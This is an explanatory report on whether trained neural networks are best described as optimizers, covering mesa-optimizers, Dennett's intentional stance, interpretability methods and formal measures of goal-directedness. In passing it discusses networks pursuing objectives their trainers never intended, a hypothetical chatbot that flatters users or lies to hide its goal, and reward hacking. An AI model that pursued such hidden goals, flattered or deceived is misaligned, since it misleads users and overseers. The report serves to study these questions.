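# When describing a trained network as an optimizer explains its behavior, and when it misleads

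## What it means to describe a network as an optimizer

People commonly predict what a trained neural network will do from either a mechanistic description, which starts from the computations its parts carry out, or an optimization description, which starts from a goal. For example, someone using an optimization description might predict that a chess program will defend its king because it is trying to win. Goals are short to state and may allow predictions in situations that nobody has examined yet, but whether those predictions hold depends on the network. This matters to AI safety researchers because many of the failures they worry about involve a network competently pursuing something its programmers never intended.

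### Networks, policies and objectives

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in numbers that encode an input (an image, a board position, a passage of text), passes them through successive layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs more numbers. The intermediate values the layers produce are called activations. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the activations vary with the input.

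When a network's output selects an action, the network computes a policy, a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each situation s. A policy can produce these probabilities in any way, so it could be a printed list of situations and moves or a program that calculates for an hour before each move.

To train a network, a programmer writes an objective that scores the network's outputs, and an algorithm (usually gradient descent) repeatedly adjusts its parameters to improve that score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the sum of the rewards the network receives after each action. For a language model, the score at first measures how well the model predicts the next word. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that once training is over, the network's actions no longer depend on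 the objective.

A utility function is also a formula that yields a score, which is one source of confusion. It states a goal precisely by scoring outcomes. For example, "reach the charger quickly" becomes U = −(number of moves until the cart reaches the charger), and a system that pursues this goal picks the action with the highest expected U in each situation. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects to reading reward as a utility function and argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot that receives reward whenever it puts trash in a can develops stronger routines for spotting and grabbing trash, and none of those routines need to refer to reward. A later note limits the essay's argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the environment.

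### Three claims that share a word

Calling a network an optimizer can mean three things. The first is that training optimized the network, which is true of every trained network and so tells us little about any one of them. The second is that the network behaves as if it pursued a goal. The goal we would infer from its actions is its behavioral objective. The third is that the network itself runs an optimization process, for instance by generating plans, scoring them, and choosing by the score. This third kind of network is a learned optimizer, for which Hubinger and colleagues coined the term mesa-optimizer, and the score it uses in its search is its internal objective.

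A network trained by optimization may or may not perform optimization itself. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap: a designer searched through possible shapes to find one that holds water in, but the cap itself does not search. Mikulik, in *Utility ≠ Reward*, distinguishes between systems that are "optimized" and systems that are "optimizing".

A network's training history also doesn't show what its goal is. Training selects networks that score well, but it doesn't follow that those networks try to score well. Turner notes that evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes and produced humans, who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for everything that goes along with reward in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network trained in a maze where every door is red, with a score of 1 for reaching a door.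 "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical scores, and only a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would show which of the two the network's behavior follows. This doesn't prove that trained networks never pursue reward, and Turner allows that some may.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect an optimization process inside a network. A model that has to produce good outputs for a wide variety of inputs may do better by searching for an answer than by memorizing one for each. Even if the model does search, its internal objective only has to agree with the training objective on the training data.

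Behavior alone doesn't show whether a network is searching for ways to reach a target. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations. A system that does search may also not appear to pursue its target. For example, a planner using a map with left and right swapped would search correctly but drive away from its target.

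### A cart and a charger

To illustrate the differences, suppose a network steers a cart on a grid with five columns (a to e) and five rows (1 to 5). The network's inputs are the cart's square, the charger's square and a map of any walls. It can move the cart right, left, up or down. In training, the charger is always on e3, there are no walls, and the cart can start anywhere.

Suppose training could have produced any of three networks. One contains a table that stores one move for each square the cart might be on, with "stop" for e3. Another contains a rule: go sideways until the cart is in the charger's column, then up or down until it arrives. The third contains a planner that compares routes on the map and takes the shortest, breaking ties in the order right, left, up, down. All three networks make the same moves from each of the 24 starting squares.

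| Situation | Table | Rule | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: charger on e3, cart on a3 | right four times; arrives | right four times; arrives | right four times; arrives |
| A wall fills c3; charger on e3, cart on a3 | right, then pushes against the wall forever | right, then pushes against the wall forever | right, up, right, right, right, down; arrives |
| Charger moves to a5; no wall, cart on c3 | right, right; stops on the empty e3 | left, left, up, up; arrives | left, left, up, up; arrives |

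Adding the wall distinguishes the planner from the table and the rule, and moving the charger distinguishes the table from the planner and the rule. A tester who tried only one of these changes would group together two networks that work differently. The wall's effect is also easy to miss, because the wall stops the table and the rule only when the cart starts on a3 or b3. From the other 21 free squares, all three networks still behave the same way.

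We can know that a network plans without knowing its goal. Suppose a fourth network plans routes to e3, whatever stands there. It performs perfectly in training. When the charger is moved to a5, the network goes right, right and stops on e3, just as the table does. If we also put a wall on d3, the table pushes against the wall, while the planner goes up, right, right, down and reaches e3, which is empty.

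Psychologists draw a similar contrast between habits and plans. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the tradeoff between them. A habit system looks up stored values, which takes little computation, but it cannot adjust to a changed environment until it has experienced the consequences. A planning system adapts quickly, but its search takes a lot of computation.

### When a description explains and when it misleads

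A description explains a network's behavior to the extent that it predicts that behavior in familiar situations, in new ones, or when someone tampers with the network's internals. The description misleads when someone relies on it and gets the wrong answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) formalizes part of this idea by defining an explanation's accuracy as the probability it assigns to the data its makers fitted it to, and its fruitfulness as the probability it assigns to data they could not yet see.

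In training, the description "it takes the shortest route to the charger" is perfectly accurate for the table, the rule and the planner. Outside training, it remains so for the planner. For the rule, it holds wherever the charger is moved on an open grid, but with a wall on c3 it fails from two of 23 squares. For the table, it fails once the charger moves. So it makes little sense to ask whether the description is accurate for carts in general, because its accuracy depends on the network and the range of situations.

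Changing a network's activations can distinguish between networks that have behaved the same so far. If an experimenter overwrites the activations that encode the charger's position so that they encode a false location, the rule and the planner should both send the cart there, and the table should behave as before. An optimization description yields predictions like these only if it also specifies where in the network the goal is and which parts of the network use it, and many such descriptions specify neither.

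Cost matters too, in information and in computation. Writing down the table's moves takes 48 bits, two for each of 24 squares. If the charger could stand anywhere, a full list would need 600 moves, and a single blocked square placed anywhere would bring it to 13,800. "Shortest route to the charger", plus the order for settling ties, covers the lot in one line. But whoever predicts with that line has to work out the shortest route every time. On this grid that is trivial; the counterpart in chess, finding the best move, is anything but. (This is the predictor's cost. What the network itself spends on choosing a move is a separate matter.)

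Requiring a goal to be simpler than the behavior it explains also rules out goals that only restate the behavior. Hubinger and colleagues observe that one can credit a bottle cap with the objective of behaving exactly like a bottle cap. That objective fits every observation, but it is useless because one must already know the behavior to state it.

Repairs to a description are harder to judge. After seeing the rule network stuck, someone who had described it as pursuing the charger could add that it is blind to walls. That addition is justified because it correctly predicts every later collision. If each new failure needed another clause, the description would gradually become a list of what happened. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, and they prefer explanations whose score no small edit can improve.

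Mechanistic descriptions have to pass the same tests, and they can also mislead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that analyzed the same algorithmic task and found contradictory mechanisms that both looked valid. Even a good account is usually partial. A circuit, the set of components researchers hold responsible for a behavior, typically explains 60–80% of the variance in that behavior, according to Barez and colleagues.

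### Looking inside

Much of the evidence about what networks do internally comes from three methods.

Probing tests whether activations contain particular information. The experimenter runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at some layer, labels them with the property of interest (such as the charger's column), and trains a small model, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy shows that the information can be recovered, but not that the network uses it. The table network receives the charger's position as an input, so a probe might well read that position from an early layer even though no move depends on it. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself. One check that Barez and colleagues describe is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

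Activation patching tests whether particular activations make a difference to the output. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then repeats the Colosseum run with the saved values copied in at one place. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that place carried information that decides between the two. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying activations from a run that shows the behavior into one that lacks it tests whether they suffice to restore it, while copying the other way tests whether the behavior needs them. Either result holds only for the kinds of input in the experiment. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices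 of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that measuring the effect differently, or corrupting the input differently, could lead to a different interpretation. Patching is also better at showing where a network carries information than how it uses that information. If copying in a new charger position made the cart turn, that would rule out the table, but the cart could still be using either the rule or the planner. To tell those apart, an experimenter would need to find the candidate routes and their scores, and show that changing a score changes the choice.

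Researchers ablate part of a network by setting its activations to zero or to their average, then check which behaviors break. If a behavior disappears, the network needed that part for it, but the part may not be specific to that behavior. For example, a part that handles English grammar will seem essential to recalling where the Colosseum is. Zeroing activations can also push the network into states that never arise in normal use, in which case the damage is weak evidence of how the network normally works. A behavior can also survive the removal of a part that normally contributes to it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that do little until another part fails and then take over its work. In one study, these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

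### Four views of what makes an optimizer

Researchers who agree on all these methods can still disagree about which networks count as optimizers. On the predictive view, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, an optimizer is a system whose behavior is best predicted by supposing that it pursues a goal. On the search view, which Hubinger and colleagues adopt, a network is an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. On the robustness view, an optimizer is a system that reaches its target from many starting points and despite obstacles. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) ascribes this flexibility to goal-directed agents. On the skeptical view, a trained network is a set of heuristics, rules that map features of a situation to an action without computing consequences,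 and the goal is an observer's interpretation of them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) takes a position close to this, arguing that measures of goal-directedness capture only how well a formal model fits a system.

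## The view that an optimizer is whatever is best predicted as one

The predictive view starts from what an observer can predict and assumes nothing about what is inside the system. Dennett developed it from 1971 onwards to explain what it means for a person, an animal or a machine to have beliefs and desires.

### Three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, that someone playing against a chess computer could use to predict its next move. From the physical stance, one predicts a thing's behavior from what it is made of and the laws of nature. This works well for a falling stone. In principle it would work for the chess computer too, but nobody could finish tracing the electrical energy through every component until the machine printed its move.

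To predict a system from the design stance, one ignores what it is made of and assumes that each part works as designed. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock, which anyone can predict will ring at the time it is set for, whether it runs on springs or a battery. If the clock has been filled with liquid helium, this prediction fails, and one can predict its behavior only from physics. A programmer could predict the chess computer from the design stance by working through its program by hand, though by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their designers to do this.

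Taking the intentional stance toward a system means treating it as a rational agent. An observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, supposes that it wants checkmate and knows where the pieces are, then looks for its best move. This seldom singles out one move, but it typically narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

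Each of these shortcuts adds an assumption. The design stance assumes that nothing is broken, and the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. When predictions conflict, the physical stance therefore overrides the design stance, which overrides the intentional stance. In this report's terms, an optimization description takes the intentional stance. A mechanistic description takes the physical stance when it calculates the output from the weights and the design stance when it assigns functions to parts of the network.

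One can take the intentional stance toward anything, which is a problem for this view. Dennett imagines someone explaining that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there. He doesn't count the lectern as a believer, because everyone already knew it would stay put and made up the desire to fit. The same objection applies to saying that a bottle cap has the goal of being a bottle cap.

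A thermostat is a harder case, since "it wants the room at 65 degrees" does help someone who knows nothing about switches predict what it will do. Dennett accepts it as a minimal case but thinks that "room" and "degrees" are too specific. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it a way to see when people were shivering and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would fit fewer other jobs, and we would have more reason to say that its goal concerned temperature.

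In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett proposes the stricter condition that the goal should unify behaviors that a mechanistic account would treat separately. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and physiology is unlikely to show what these have in common. This seems a good test for networks as well. A thermostat would fail it because it has one mechanism and one response, so the mechanism already groups everything that the goal would.

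### When a pattern is real

A goal that helps predict a network's behavior might still be a convenient fiction. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks when a pattern in data is really there. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each frame, a program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black bars, and then added random noise.

Sending a frame of black and white dots one by one takes 900 bits. The sender can instead transmit the rule (ten black, ten white, and so on) with a list of exceptions. Identifying each wrong dot takes ten bits, so nine exceptions take 90 bits, and the rule adds a little more. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

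Noise reduces the saving. If a fraction p of the dots is wrong, the most efficient code for the exceptions needs about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That is 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong, 730 bits at 25%, and all 900 at 50%. In Dennett's noisiest frame, nobody can see the bars, and using the rule saves no bits.

All this reproduces the frame exactly. Someone who doesn't need every dot can drop the exceptions and say only "bars, with 25% noise". This description gets a quarter of the dots wrong, but anyone who used it to bet on the next dot would still make money. Dennett imagines two such bettors, Jones and Brown. Jones relies on the bars and budgets for frequent errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his more complicated description is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real. Jones replies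 that he is getting just as rich with less work. On Dennett's account both patterns are real, and the choice between them depends on how much money errors lose and how much effort the calculation takes.

Dennett uses John Conway's Game of Life to move from describing dots to describing goals. The game runs on a grid of cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbors. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and all others go off. This rule predicts every future state without error. People who watch the grid nevertheless start talking about gliders, which are five-cell shapes that creep diagonally across it, and eaters, which destroy gliders. Predictions in these terms are much quicker but sometimes fail when stray debris breaks a glider.

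In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer in Conway's Game of Life, using roughly ten trillion cells, and have it play chess against itself. An observer who knew this could predict the grid's future by looking for White's best move, rather than updating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. The chess description predicts wrongly whenever the program plays badly or debris hits the machine, and it leaves out nearly everything about individual cells, but it still describes a real pattern by Dennett's criterion.

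### The case for applying this to networks

A trained network resembles the Life grid in that anyone who has the weights can follow every step of the arithmetic and still have no idea what the network will do. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A person doing one per second would need more than 6,000 years to predict one token. Predicting that the network "will try to win" or "will try to answer the question" takes far less work.

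A computer can do the same arithmetic in a fraction of a second, which weakens the argument somewhat. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of a network to see what it will do, which nobody can do with a person. But running the network doesn't predict its behavior on inputs nobody has thought of, and outsiders can't run a model whose weights a company keeps private. Knowing the right goal lets us predict behavior in both cases. The same goal also works for other networks, because White's best move is a good guess at what any strong chess program would play.

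The raw weights are also the weakest alternative to describing a network by its goal. A short account of what the network's parts do, such as the rule that sends the cart sideways and then up or down, may be as easy to use as a goal and lead to fewer wrong predictions. The case for the predictive view is strongest where no such account exists, as with most of what large language models do.

### What philosophers say language models want

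Dennett's theory belongs to a family of views called interpretationism, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior is complex enough and is best explained by them. Philosophers who start from this view have reached different conclusions about language models.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, argues that these models have a great many beliefs and a single desire. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether the novelist Balzac ever married, where he married, where the bride was that day, and where a reader named Sally should go to see the town where her favorite author, Balzac, was married. Each time, the model fitted its reply to the question and gave the place as Berdychiv, in Ukraine, though in another trial it gave Paris. Frankish thinks one could have predicted these replies only by crediting the model with the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.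 On his account, the design stance lets one predict only that the reply will be appropriate, which is as much as one could say about a model trained on a language one doesn't know. This seems a little hasty, because one could predict much the same replies without mentioning beliefs, by assuming that the model repeats what its training text says about Balzac and adapts it to the question.

Frankish finds it harder to say what a language model desires. People inform and warn each other because cooperation serves their needs, and he sees no need that a language model would meet by informing anyone. He bases his solution on the chess computer, which we can treat as having no motive beyond playing chess. He proposes that a language model wants only to play the "chat game", in which the player produces replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear by the standards of human conversation.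 Users can change the rules, for instance by asking for fiction or verse. He rejects the alternative that the model wants to predict the next word, because anyone using that assumption to predict its behavior would need detailed beliefs about word sequences in every context, which would be no easier than working from the model's design.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are less sure that there is a goal to find. They write that, for an interpretationist, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, so its actions must be consistent enough to promote something. They see instability as the most serious threat, because slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behavior.

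Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence on the other side, some of it from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had previously played the responder. They think this suggests that the model could use game theory, though it is also an example of the instability worry, that earlier text changes later behavior. They find coding agents more striking. These are language models with access to files and other tools, and they break a task into subgoals, run tests, and revise the plan when it fails.

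Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons not to read much into this: the agent's goal comes from the user's prompt, each session starts without memory of the last, and training, system prompts and user instructions may pull an agent in different directions with no clear ranking among them. The third reason matters most for prediction. A goal can predict behavior just as well when someone else supplied it, but a single goal can't fully describe a mix of tendencies.

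Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two ways to answer the objection that a model's goals are unstable. One is to treat each session as a separate agent, so that the agent playing chess today is not the one that wrote poetry yesterday. This keeps the goals but makes them much less useful, because what an observer learns in one session no longer carries over to the next. The other is to posit one stable goal behind all the sessions, such as pleasing the user, and to explain inconsistent statements as lies. That description would be powerful if it held up, but an observer can excuse nearly any failed prediction by saying the model was lying, and Dennett treats increasingly elaborate excuses as the sign that an interpretation is wrong. They leave the matter open and ask for experiments on how well a model's plans survive changes of prompt.

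"It plays the chat game" and "it pleases the user" predict the same replies in most conversations. When a user would rather hear something false, the first predicts a truthful reply and the second predicts flattery. Frankish also attributes more desires to humans than to chatbots because human talk is part of a much larger web of activity. Coding agents now do much more than talk, so by his own standard a single desire may no longer be enough to describe them.

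### Does the verdict depend on who is predicting?

If an optimizer is whatever is best predicted as one, a cleverer observer might find fewer of them. An engineer, for example, can predict what a thermostat will do without attributing desires to it. In 1971 Dennett said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Ten years later he wanted to discourage the more radical reading of this claim, and his argument starts from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick.

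Dennett argues that Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting anything, would still be missing something objective. He therefore rejects the idea that humans are believers only from a human point of view. The Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares. But they wouldn't see that countless other finger movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market, because these are all ways of ordering 500 shares and physics has no term for that.

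Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. They observe a woman answer the phone, repeat the caller's news that he is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and ask him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, after calculating every turn and braking maneuver on the way. To the Martian, the human's success with so little information looks like magic. Dennett concludes that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it works is a fact about the system.

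This answers part of the objection by showing that a pattern can exist whether or not a given observer needs it. But it doesn't establish that the goal is the best description, because which description is best depends on how much errors and computation matter to the observer. A chess player facing a program can tolerate a description that is wrong one time in ten, but someone deciding whether to let a network run a power station probably can't.

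Dennett also accepts that two interpretations of the same person could both be compact and reliable over the long run, yet disagree about a crucial case. This is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on a network's goal. In his example, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Whoever is wrong can attribute the error to noise, as both have done with their smaller errors. Dennett holds that no deeper fact need settle which of them described her real beliefs.

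He had earlier called this possibility practically negligible for human beings. He borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which the longer a coded message is, the smaller the chance that two unrelated decipherings both make sense of it. Human behavior is like a very long message, but the record of a network that has only navigated mazes with red doors is short, and the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" both fit it perfectly.

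Millhouse (2021) offers a stricter criterion than Dennett's, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. This would count against goals that fit only because the observer put a lot of work into the interpretation. Other researchers have turned Dennett's idea into numerical measures of how well a goal predicts behavior.

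### Block's lookup machine

The best-known objection to judging a system by its behavior comes from the philosopher Ned Block. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could therefore behave identically in every actual and possible circumstance and still differ in whether their behavior is intelligent. Block imagines a machine whose makers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It answers as an intelligent person would, but it does so only by looking up each reply.

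Anyone who defines an optimizer by prediction seems forced to say that the machine has goals, because assuming that it wants to answer the question predicts its output very well. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behavior shows this without anyone having to look inside. A defender of Dennett could instead accept that the machine has goals, because the stored conversations do contain a pattern, and a goal describes it in far less space than the full list.

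The more practical reply is that such a list would be too large to build. If each word of a 1,000-word conversation allowed only ten sensible continuations, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett makes a related argument about brains: small additions to what a system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity, so a finite system with very varied behavior must work by some compact, extendable principle. Likewise, if attributing a goal to a network with a few hundred billion weights predicts its behavior across a huge variety of inputs, that is decent evidence that the network isn't a plain list.

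However, predicting a network well by describing it as an optimizer isn't evidence that it contains a goal. Dennett made a second set of bar frames by a different process. He scattered black dots thickly around five centers, then repeatedly picked a small window at random and gave every dot in it the majority color. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step specified bars with edges. He thinks the order visible in human behavior could likewise come from many small processes, without any matching structure in the brain. The two kinds of frame differ in detail, since the second process more often puts an edge one dot out of place. Dennett thinks an observer can reasonably ignore this difference and still call them bars.

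When predicting a network, we can ignore such differences only on inputs where they don't change its behavior. Block stipulates that his machine matches an intelligent speaker in every possible circumstance, so no conversation within its limits could distinguish it from the speaker. Real networks have no such guarantee. Suppose the cart's table listed the right move for every position of the cart and charger with any one square blocked. On those grids, the cart would drive exactly as the planner does, and "shortest route to the charger" would predict both perfectly. If a second square were blocked, the planner would still find a route if one existed, but the table would have no entry for that grid.

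## Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

Dennett explains when a goal is a useful predictor, but he gives no formula for how useful it is. A formula would let researchers compare two networks, or two goals proposed for the same network. Several groups have tried to supply one, but *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still treats it as an open problem to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough for measuring AI systems.

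### Why some goal always fits

Every policy maximizes some utility function, so finding one that a network's policy maximizes doesn't show that the network is an optimizer. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves this with a simple construction. Given any policy π, let the reward be 0 for each action that π sometimes takes in a situation and −1 for each action that it never takes there. No policy can receive a total above 0, and π receives exactly 0, so π is optimal. If π always does the same thing in the same situation, it is the only optimal policy, because any departure from it lowers the total.

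The cart that follows its table of moves into a wall and keeps pushing therefore perfectly maximizes a reward for making exactly those moves. This reward takes as many bits to write down as the table and, like the goals of the lectern and the bottle cap, only restates the behavior. So the fact that a network's behavior fits some goal is no evidence about the network.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, mention two ways to avoid this problem. One is to penalize complicated utility functions, and the other is to score goals that refer only to outcomes and not to the system's own actions. Their own measure uses the second. An older measure compares goals with simple rules that don't involve goals, and can penalize both for their length.

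### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and computes the probability that it is an "agent" rather than a "device". The observer describes a device with a rule that maps past inputs and outputs to the next output, and an agent with a utility function that it approximately maximizes. A device rule need not match anything inside the system, so it is looser than a mechanistic description.

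The observer doesn't know in advance which rule or which goal to try, and so averages over many of them:

M_d = Σ w_d × (probability that device d would produce these outputs)

M_g = Σ w_u × (probability that an agent pursuing u would produce these outputs)

The weights are prior probabilities and add up to 1 in each sum. Agents can make mistakes: each takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the observer averages over the possible values of ε. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

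P(agent | outputs) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four colored balloons. They gave agents only four possible goals, one per balloon. A device could react only to its own last move and to what was in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons), which makes 24 contexts. The device mixture learns a response to each context from the triangle's moves. If the triangle has met a context n times and made a certain move k of those times, the mixture gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) the next time.

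The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, −ln M, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four moves gives a score of ln 4, or 1.39, per step. Dividing a score by ln 2 converts it to bits, the unit Dennett used to measure his descriptions of dots.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Heads straight for a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
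| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Follows walls, turning whenever it meets one | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds. For the straight run it is 6.85, which makes an agent about 940 times more probable than a device. The agent description does well here because a single goal predicts every move. Suppose 20 moves in a row were each the only best move toward one balloon. The agent mixture would score at most ln 4 + ln 21, or 4.4, while guessing would score 27.7. The ln 4 comes from not knowing which balloon is the goal, and the ln 21 comes from not knowing the error rate.

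The roundabout trip is still classified as an agent's, with odds of nearly 100,000 to 1. The paper attributes this to the balloon being hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps. For the circling triangle, guessing without assuming any goal would score 34.7, which is better than the score from assuming that it wants a balloon.

In the random run, the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, even though guessing would score 138.6, which beats both descriptions. This weakness arises because the calculation assumes that every system is either an agent or a device. Anyone using the measure should therefore look at the two scores as well as the probability.

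The result also depends on which agents the observer includes in the mixture. None of them had the goal of avoiding walls, which an onlooker might attribute to the wall-following triangle, so the score of 45.55 shows only that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon. Orseau and colleagues think the simple rule "turn right at a wall" removes the appearance of purpose anyway. That seems plausible, but they didn't test the rule against a wall-avoiding agent.

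This dependence is clear in another run, where the triangle heads toward one balloon and then changes course for another. The device mixture scores 64.5 (lower is better), and an agent that must keep one goal throughout scores 92.1, so the triangle looks like a device. If the agent may switch goals, it scores 30.3, and the odds overwhelmingly favor describing the triangle as an agent.

Allowing switches could bring back the original problem, because an agent that changed its goal at every step could fit any path. The mixture prevents this by penalizing each switch. The penalty at step t is roughly ln(t + 1) + ln 4. At step 30 this is about 4.8, so a switch improves the fit only if the new goal then predicts at least four moves that the observer would otherwise have to guess. Someone still has to decide to allow switches and how large the penalty should be.

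### Paying for computation

Four goals and 24 contexts are very restrictive. In principle, the observer could include every device that a computer program can describe and give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. This weighting, the Solomonoff prior, ignores how long a program runs, and it blurs the distinction between agents and devices. One of the programs contains a general-purpose planner, and adding a goal to it produces a "device" that makes exactly the moves the agent would make. If the planner takes c bits, the device mixture can never do more than about c bits worse than the agent mixture, so the evidence for a goal can't grow beyond about c bits, however long the observer watches.

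A speed prior penalizes running time as well as description length, so the planning device is penalized for the time it spends planning. This gives the agent description an unfair advantage, because the formula doesn't count the computation needed to find an agent's best moves. If every device can also be written as an agent, nearly everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the utility function's length, so that a function of length ℓ gets a weight of 2^−2ℓ.

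Doubling looks rather arbitrary. The observer has to decide how much weight to give computation relative to description length, as Dennett's two bettors did. This choice matters most for large networks. Orseau and colleagues expect the goal description to suit the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, even when that network plays without searching ahead. "It wants to win at Go" is indeed much shorter than the network's weights, which are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the comparison looks much less one-sided once the computation needed to find winning moves also counts.

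### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of sorting systems into agents and devices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much a goal improves predictions of a system's decisions over guessing.

To calculate it, they first need to know what someone pursuing a utility function U would do. An agent might pursue U well or badly, so they consider every level of expected utility that a policy could achieve. For each level they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as random as it can be while still achieving that level. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how well it does. In a Markov decision process, where the agent sees the current state and each new state depends only on the last state and action, these policies have the form

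π_β(a|s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the utility to expect after taking action a in state s, adjusted for the policy's own randomness later on. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy settles on the best one. A negative β describes a policy that tends to choose badly. MEG uses whichever β predicts the actual policy π best:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(a|s) − ln(1/|A|) ) ],

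where |A| is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

Their example is a mouse that moves toward cheese with probability 0.8. The cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model then predicts a move toward the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. With this β, the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing each direction with probability ½ gives ln ½ = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69.

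0.19 nats is 0.28 bits, which is exactly 1 − H(0.2). Describing a frame with 20% noise as Dennett's bars would save the same amount per dot. So in this simple case MEG measures the same thing as his criterion, with "toward the cheese" as the pattern instead of "ten black, ten white".

### What the measure guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of MEG. One is that it stays the same if someone multiplies the utility function by any nonzero number or adds a constant to it. Doubling U halves the best β, so the predictions don't change. This matters because a utility function has no natural units. If one plugged U directly into the standard formula for inferring goals, with no β to adjust, the mouse that always finds the cheese would seem to care more about 2U than about U (average log-probabilities of −0.018 and −0.13). Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that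 always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could attach a minus sign to the score in such cases.

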